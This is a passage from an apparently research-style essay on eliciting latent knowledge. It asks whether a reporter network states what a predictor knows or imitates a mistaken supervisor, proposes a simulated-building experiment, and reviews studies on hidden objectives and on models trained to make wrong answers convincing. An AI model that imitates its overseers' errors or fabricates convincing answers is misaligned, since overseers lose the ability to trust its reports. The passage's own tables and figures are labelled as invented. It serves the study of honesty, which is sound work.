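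More labels eliminate accidental matches. Suppose a predictor has a million yes-or-no features unrelated to the diamond, each with an even chance of matching any given label. With 20 labels, about one feature will match them all by luck, since 10⁶ / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.95. With 40 labels, the expected number falls to about a millionth. A reporter can also combine features, such as by answering yes when two of them differ. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that match all 40 labels is about 0.45. Each further label halves that number, and a few thousand labels would rule out any simple combination that matches by luck.

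Labels can't rule out an interpretation that is built to fit them. A reporter could work out what the supervisor would say, then interpret that answer as referring to whichever features of the predictor make it true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, though not necessarily one that fits inside a given network. Such a reporter would be much like a human simulator, except that its answers would correspond to real features of the predictor. An engineer who checked only for such a correspondence would approve it. Only the supervisor gives feedback in this training, and the supervisor can't tell when the reporter has misread the predictor, whereas speakers of a foreign language can correct someone who mistranslates it.

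*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the convergence studies. Unless something determines what a representation is about, a high similarity score may reflect a spurious correlation rather than a shared way of representing the world.

One proposed remedy is to train the reporter on the judgments of experts who analyse how networks work, and to track the predictor's concepts as they form during training. Training would then favour a reporter that uses the predictor's structure, though the reporter would also learn any mistake the experts made consistently. It would also help if the predictor shared human concepts, because the simplest interpretation would then more often be the intended one.

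The probing experiments suggest that a direction that represents truth in one context can represent something else in another, though this doesn't always happen. Probes trained on easy, correctly labelled questions mostly kept tracking the truth in the "quirky" models, but the probe trained on comparisons of numbers tracked political leaning instead when it scored political statements.

### What keeps a model's concepts human

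Training a model to predict human text strongly favors representing the concepts writers use, because those concepts help predict what they write. This makes a short translation from the model's concepts to human ones more likely for anything people write about, but the model may use different concepts for everything else it computes. Christiano and colleagues expect that if models become less comprehensible as they surpass people, it will be harder to tell whether a model is stating what it believes or predicting what a person would say.

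Reinforcement learning could move a model's concepts away from human ones, because it rewards good results whichever concepts produced them. A little evidence so far suggests that the effect is not large. When Koepke and colleagues excluded models trained to follow instructions or to imitate another model's reasoning, the flattening among newer language models remained, so these later stages of training do not seem to have caused it. But the test measured agreement about captioned pictures, and reinforcement learning may change concepts in areas like programming or planning long before it changes how a model represents a car.

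The starting point probably matters as well, because a language model later trained by reinforcement learning already has human concepts to build on, while AlphaZero started with none. Yet earlier work cited by Schut and colleagues found human-like chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which suggests that a shared task can produce shared concepts without any text. Chess makes this unusually likely, because the board, rules and objective are the same for AlphaZero and human players.

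Systems that learn from raw sensor data have less in common with people. Huh and colleagues note that robotics has no standard way to represent the state of the world, and that a system with one narrow purpose may do best with shortcuts detached from reality. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly begun to study convergence in models that predict how actions change the environment. The SmartVault's predictor would be such a model.

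## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

A larger model usually knows more and predicts people better, and it may represent the world in less familiar concepts, so an experiment that varies only model size can't show which of these changes affected the model's answers. Researchers need experiments that vary one of them at a time. They could start with the test proposed in Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, which examines whether a model that reports what it knows on some subjects will do the same on a subject its supervisors can't check.

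### Holding out a category of knowledge

One experiment would use a language model that has learned to predict English and French text but has seen few translations. Its supervisors speak only English. With a textbook and a dictionary, they can check its answers about French grammar and the literal meaning of phrases, but not about tone, such as whether a writer is angry or sad. The model must have learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next words. Engineers would train it to answer correctly about grammar and literal meaning, and bilingual speakers would then score its answers about tone.

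Christiano guessed that this version would fail, and he proposed also training the model to give plausible answers about tone. English speakers can recognize an answer of the wrong kind, such as "*en colère* means 'angry'" when the question was whether the writer is angry or sad. Penalizing such replies teaches the model what kind of answer to give. It can then score well either by reporting the tone or by making up something convincing. Supervisors can make fabrication harder by comparing the claimed tone with the literal meaning, or by asking about the same construction in several contexts. Christiano thought that telling the truth in every category might then be the easiest policy to learn.

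This training might instead make wrong answers harder to spot, as happened when Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval. An experimenter could add the checks one at a time and see whether the model's accuracy about tone approaches that of a model trained on correct answers to the same questions. If accuracy stops improving well below that level while the answers become more convincing, the model has learned to make wrong answers look right.

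Because some categories are harder than others, Christiano recommends testing two models on the same category, one trained on it and one with it held out. Suppose the category is tone, and the model trained on it gets 8 percent of the answers wrong while the other gets 15 percent wrong. Some of the 7-point difference may come from bluffing, but the first model may also have learned things about tone from its labels that the other never learned.

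Models usually generalize better from a thousand varied categories than from a few. Christiano still wanted only three to five, because he thought the real problem would have no more. He sorts questions into four groups: those people answer quickly, those that need careful thought, those where careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch, and those people never get right. Training can cover every group except the last. Training therefore includes two steps up in difficulty, and the model has to generalize to a third. Adding a thousand topics to the first group wouldn't add another step, though variety within a group might help, and experimenters could measure how much.

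The same design works with other ways of splitting the training and test data. Engineers could train a translator on texts up to an eighth-grade reading level and test it on college texts, or train it on German and Spanish and test it on French. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) uses a related approach to get models to report hidden objectives. In its training conversations, the assistant answers a factual question and the user then asks whether the answer was true. The assistant learns to admit the mistake if it called cell death from injury "apoptosis", and to stand by its answer if it gave the correct term, "necrosis", so always confessing would not fit the training. Learning to admit factual errors is meant to generalize to admitting hidden objectives.

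Pretraining may favour honest answers about French, so Christiano suggested games as an alternative. Engineers could train a model that plays Go and understands English to say whether a group of stones is safe from capture, then ask it a kind of question it wasn't trained to answer, such as which of two shapes is stronger. But people have written so much about Go that a language model may have read good answers to both kinds of question. A model that plays StarCraft and was trained on no text about the game would be a better test. Christiano still thought language was the easiest place to start, and that it was reasonable to move to other domains after a positive result.

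Wang, Westover and Zhao tested a similar idea without language in *Off-Distribution Generalization of Transformers for Shortest Paths*. They trained a small network to find the length of the shortest path between points 1 and 2 in random graphs of 3 to 15 points. They expected it to learn the distances from point 1 to other points on that path in the process. They then briefly trained it to report those distances in graphs of up to 7 points and tested it on graphs of up to 15.

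The network's root-mean-square error was about 0.12 steps on the graphs used for this second stage of training and 0.38 on the wider range, so much of its ability to report distances carried over. For points off the shortest path, the error was about 7 to 8.5 steps. The network had little reason to know those distances, so these errors don't show that it knew the answers and failed to report them. The experiment also had no supervisor with false beliefs for the network to imitate.

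### What a discriminating test needs

A test for imitation has to rule out more ordinary reasons for a model to fail on a held-out category and check whether the model's wrong answers match the supervisor's beliefs.

Experimenters first have to show that the predictor knows the fact, because failing to elicit a fact it doesn't know is not evidence of dishonesty. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test where the model had no suitable concept. In each pair of poems, the one that mentioned the sun counted as better. The paper's method, which searches for labels that fit together well according to the model, did no better than chance because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

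*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) elicits a model's belief with a separate prompt that gives it no reason to lie, but a consistent human simulator would answer that prompt with the supervisor's belief too. The predictor's forecasts are better evidence of what the model believes. For example, it might correctly forecast that a jeweller's test will expose a fake.

The predictor must also be able to predict what the supervisor believes, and do so accurately enough for imitation to pay. Suppose a share *e* of the labels is wrong. A reporter that always tells the truth matches 1 − *e* of them. A reporter that tries to imitate the supervisor, and predicts its belief correctly in a share *r* of cases, matches *r*. Imitation fits the labels better only if

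*r* > 1 − *e*.

Suppose 5 percent of the labels are wrong and the reporter can predict the supervisor's label correctly 93 percent of the time. Honest answers would then match 95 percent of the labels, while imitating the supervisor would match only 93 percent, so an honest result would show only that the model was poor at imitation. Experimenters should also measure the reporter's accuracy at predicting the supervisor, *r*, on the cases where the supervisor is wrong. If the supervisor is usually right, a model can score well on *r* overall just by knowing the truth.

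Disagreement cases have to be numerous, and the questions need more than two possible answers. With a yes-or-no question, any answer that isn't the truth is automatically the supervisor's, so a confused reporter would look like an imitator. With four options, a reporter that guesses at random picks the truth 25 percent of the time, the supervisor's answer 25 percent of the time and some other answer 50 percent of the time. If *p* is the true share of answers of one kind, the standard error of its estimate from 400 independent cases is

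√(*p*(1 − *p*)/400) ≤ √(0.25/400) = 0.025,

or at most 2.5 percentage points.

Differences between training runs can add much more uncertainty. In the arithmetic experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the rate at which models wrongly agreed with the user had a standard deviation of 15.8 points across nine runs. The standard error of the average was 15.8/√9 ≈ 5.3 points, no matter how many sums each model answered. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take about 40 runs. Experimenters should also report each run separately, because an average of 50 percent truthful answers could mean that every reporter answers truthfully half the time, or that half of the reporters are honest and the rest imitate the supervisor.

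The answers must not have appeared in pretraining, and neither should close equivalents. Asking about an invented world meets this requirement more reliably than searching trillions of words for leaked answers.

Finally, experimenters need to control the labels. If they train only on cases the supervisor gets right, the training environment is what Friedl and colleagues call ambiguous, and inductive bias determines whether the model learns to answer honestly or to imitate the supervisor. They should also add systematic errors to the labels at known rates and compare the results with those from clean labels.

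### A design with two factors

An experiment with the following design, whose settings are invented, could meet all these requirements. A simulated building has four rooms, numbered 0 to 3, and contains a gem that thieves can move between rooms or swap for a copy. Cameras film the rooms, and an inspector sometimes opens a room and tests what is inside. The supervisor is a short program that sees only the camera pictures and believes the gem is in the room where they last showed it. The reporter must say which room holds the gem.

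The predictor consists of two networks, and the reporter can read internal states from both. The world network predicts the pictures and the inspector's findings. The supervisor network predicts the supervisor's actions, such as which door it will lock. Engineers vary how much the predictor learns about the supervisor's behaviour by training the supervisor network on 0, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million examples. These examples contain the supervisor's actions but no statements about the gem, so the predictor learns about the supervisor's beliefs without being trained to predict the supervisor's answers.

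The engineers separately vary how much the predictor's encoding differs from the supervisor's terms. Inside the world network, they replace the gem's room number with *k* records, each a number from 0 to 3. The room number is the remainder after dividing the sum of the records by 4. If the records are 3, 2 and 2, their sum is 7 and the gem is in room 3. The engineers choose all but one of the records at random and set the last so that the sum gives the correct room. A reader therefore needs every record, as in the example of the two boxes. Fixed layers then turn the records back into a room number before the network forecasts an inspection. The predictor still encodes and uses the gem's location, but the reporter can read only the records. Setting *k* from 1 to 5 gives five levels of difference.

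Training the two networks separately lets engineers make either the truth or the supervisor's beliefs harder to read without affecting the other. If they scrambled the whole state of a single network, both would become harder to read.

The rule for combining five records is about as short as the rule for combining two, but it may be much harder to learn by gradient descent. The engineers therefore have to measure how hard truthful reporting and imitation are to learn. For each of the 25 combinations, they train two extra reporters on a separate set of questions that includes disagreement cases. They train one on true labels and the other on the supervisor's beliefs, and count how many labels each needs to reach 90 percent accuracy on new disagreement cases. If the truthful reporter needs 4,000 labels and the imitating one needs 500, imitation takes one-eighth as many labels to learn in that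 combination.

Engineers should also check that the reporter's architecture can express both solutions. Wang and colleagues did this for shortest paths by setting a network's weights by hand. When they disturbed the weights, gradient descent brought the error back down. Engineers could similarly build an honest reporter by hand for each value of *k*, disturb it and train it again. If it recovers in a combination where ordinary training rarely produces honest answers, an honest solution exists but training seldom finds it from the usual starting point.

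In the main test, the engineers train new reporters, each on 2,000 questions that the supervisor labelled correctly. They then give each reporter 400 cases where the supervisor's answer differs from the truth, and record how often it follows the truth, the supervisor or neither. In two further versions, they include supervisor errors in the training labels, 20 (1 percent) in one version and 100 (5 percent) in the other.

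To test familiarity, another version adds captions to the predictor's pretraining that correctly state where other objects are, such as keys and cups, but never mention the gem. The predictor therefore becomes familiar with the kind of true statement the reporter will have to make. A comparison version uses captions that state where the supervisor believes those objects are.

With 40 runs for each combination, one version needs 1,000 reporters. This is feasible if the simulated building is about as simple as the graphs in the shortest-path study. Wang and colleagues' network had about 550,000 parameters and trained in roughly three hours on one consumer graphics card. The second stage used about one-hundredth as many passes through the data, so it would have taken around two minutes if each pass took equally long. At that speed, training 1,000 reporters would take about 31 hours.

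### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations of benign generalization make different predictions about these reporters. Under "translation bias", training favours the direct translator regardless of the resources it needs. Under "lower cost", training finds the reporter that needs fewer resources. Under "label errors", reporters stay honest until training includes enough of the supervisor's mistakes. Under "familiarity", training selects the kind of answer that pretraining contained.

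| Explanation | Clean labels | More label errors | Truthful captions | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation bias | Truth in all 25 combinations | Truth | Truth | Reporters follow the supervisor more as translation gets costlier |
| Lower cost | Truth where translation is cheaper, supervisor elsewhere | Supervisor in more combinations | Truth in more combinations, if captions make translation cheaper | Reporters follow the truth where imitation is many times cheaper |
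| Label errors | Truth in all 25 combinations | Supervisor, above a similar error rate everywhere | Truth | Reporters imitate despite clean labels, or ignore added errors |
| Familiarity | No consistent preference | Little change | Truth in all 25 combinations | Captions make no difference |

The translation-bias and label-error explanations predict the same results when the labels are clean, so honest answers in all 25 combinations would support both equally. Only the versions with faulty labels can distinguish them. Likewise, a success with clean labels in an existing experiment doesn't show what would happen if the labels had systematic errors.

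The effects of familiarity and of needing fewer labels are harder to separate, because captions may work by making the truth easier to read. Suppose captions reduce the number of labels a truthful reporter needs from 4,000 to 400. The engineers can look for a combination without captions in which the truthful reporter also needs 400 labels and imitation needs as many as it does with captions. If the number of labels needed explains the result, reporters in the two combinations should behave alike. If familiarity has its own effect, the reporters trained with captions should be more honest.

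Answers that follow neither the truth nor the supervisor would count against translation bias, since training would have failed to find the translator, but they wouldn't support imitation either. The reporter might have learned nothing useful or picked up some other feature. Canavan and colleagues found a clear example of the latter when they tested whether methods could identify sexually explicit comments from a news site. The answers from nearly every method matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better. In the simulated building, experimenters should record features such as where the guard is standing and check whether these explain the remaining answers.

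Recording the reporter's answers at intervals during training would give further evidence. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites studies from 2019 in which networks learned simpler functions earlier. If functions that need less computation are roughly the simpler ones, the reporter that needs less computation should appear first. With faulty labels, a reporter might answer honestly at first and later imitate the supervisor, and testing only at the end of training would miss the change.

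### Why two levels are too few

An experiment with only two levels of each factor would reproduce the four combinations of easy or hard translation and easy or hard imitation, but leave much of what the explanations predict untested. The next table gives invented results for clean labels, as the percentage of answers that match the truth.

| Records per fact | No supervisor examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
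|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 41 |
| 3 | 96 | 94 | 90 | 38 | 9 |
| 5 | 93 | 85 | 35 | 10 | 7 |

With one record per fact, testing only 0 and 10,000 supervisor examples would show honesty falling from 97 to 95 percent, which might suggest that supervisor modelling hardly matters. Testing only 0 and 1 million would show a large drop, but not whether it was gradual or sudden.

The position of the drop also helps tell the explanations apart. In these figures, it comes earlier as translation takes more resources, as we would expect if training favors the reporter that needs fewer. If reporters instead imitated the supervisor whenever the predictor could forecast it accurately enough, regardless of the resources translation took, the drop would come at the same number of supervisor examples in every row. Comparing the drop with the measured resource use gives a stricter test.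 If reporters switch where translation and imitation need equal resources, resource use is a good explanation. If they keep answering truthfully until imitation needs only a tenth as much, training has a bias towards honesty that resource use doesn't capture, though large enough differences in resource use can overcome it.

Several levels also let experimenters test how well they can extrapolate. They could estimate the pattern from the encodings that take less computation and the smaller amounts of supervisor training, publish a forecast for the remaining combinations, and only then train those reporters. Predicting the behaviour of more capable models from present results requires forecasts of this kind, and here experimenters could learn within days whether they were right.

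### How close existing studies come

Some published experiments already meet several of the requirements.

| Study | Does the model know the fact? | Can it predict the supervisor? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, weak-to-strong training | Often | Trivially, when the prompt gives the supervisor's answer; otherwise unclear | Many answers were probably in pretraining |
| Mallen and colleagues, "quirky" models | Yes, for most questions | It reproduces Bob's errors, which follow a simple rule | The probes' labels gave no reason to copy Bob |
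| Roger and colleagues, measurement tampering | Uncertain | It predicts measurements, not beliefs | A failure may reflect missing knowledge |
| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, arithmetic | Almost certainly | The prompt describes the evaluator | The evaluator rewards agreement and has no mistaken belief |
| Canavan and colleagues | For some tasks | The prompt may state an opinion | They vary salience, not the cost of imitation or translation |
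| Wang and colleagues, shortest paths | Probably, on the path | There is no supervisor | Imitation is impossible |

None of the studies in the table varies both factors. OpenAI's test with the supervisor's answer in the prompt comes closest to varying how hard imitation is while leaving the truth equally easy to read, but it compares only the two extremes, ordinary prompts and prompts that make imitation almost effortless. The experiments with planted errors better meet a different requirement, because the researchers knew that the model could give both answers.

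In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accurate descriptions of the evaluator made models more truthful. This result is compatible with the idea that predicting a supervisor encourages imitation, because the test prompt described a strict evaluator, and a model that adapted to that evaluator would tend to answer correctly. The reporters in the simulated building receive no such description. Adding one would show whether a reporter that imitates a careless supervisor becomes honest when the prompt describes a supervisor who can see everything.

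Canavan and colleagues added three distractions to mathematics problems, which comes closer to the graded comparison that the design requires. But they inferred how salient each distraction was from how much it lowered accuracy, so salience can't independently explain the drop. Researchers could avoid this circularity by counting the labels a probe needs to detect each distraction before testing whether the distraction misleads other methods.

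### What simulated buildings leave open

The difficulty of learning each reporter may affect a network with half a million parameters differently from a large language model. The small network starts with few ready-made features, so it has to build most of what it reports, while a large model may only need to select a feature it already has. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether the switch between reporters stays at the same ratio of difficulty. Experimenters could cautiously extrapolate to larger models if that ratio changed steadily with size, but they would have little basis for prediction if it changed irregularly.

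The planted supervisor is artificial too. A program that treats the last picture it saw as accurate is much simpler than a person, and a separate network that forecasts its actions is easier to find than whatever a language model has learned about people. In the models that Steele and colleagues studied, the same storage held both beliefs and reality, and a separate component selected between them. Engineers could get closer to this arrangement by training a single network to forecast both the building and the supervisor, but they would have less control over the two costs.

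A more natural test would use human judgments that can be checked against a recorded answer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* has a model read two blog posts and decide which one a man wrote, a task chosen because pretrained models are far better at it than people. Experimenters could collect people's guesses, train a reporter only on pairs where most people guess correctly, and test it on pairs where most people are wrong. The drawback is that a language model has probably read many blogs by identified authors, and many stereotypes about how men and women write, during pretraining.

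The records are only one kind of unfamiliar encoding, and a much tidier one than the mismatches ARC worries about most. Reporters might fail with five records simply because gradient descent is bad at this sort of arithmetic. Experimenters should therefore try several unrelated encodings and check whether reporters give similar answers for encodings of similar measured difficulty.

A perfect result would also leave the worst case open. If all 1,000 reporters in one version answered honestly, the experimenters could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 percent of reporters trained in the same way would fail. That figure comes from solving (1 − *x*)<sup>1000</sup> = 0.05 for the failure rate *x*, and it assumes that the runs are independent. It doesn't apply to a sixth record or a different encoding, which ARC's breaker could choose. The opposite result would settle more.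 If reporters reliably imitated the supervisor with clean labels, while the predictor demonstrably knew the truth, pessimists would have their first working example of a reversal, although it would be limited to a four-room building.
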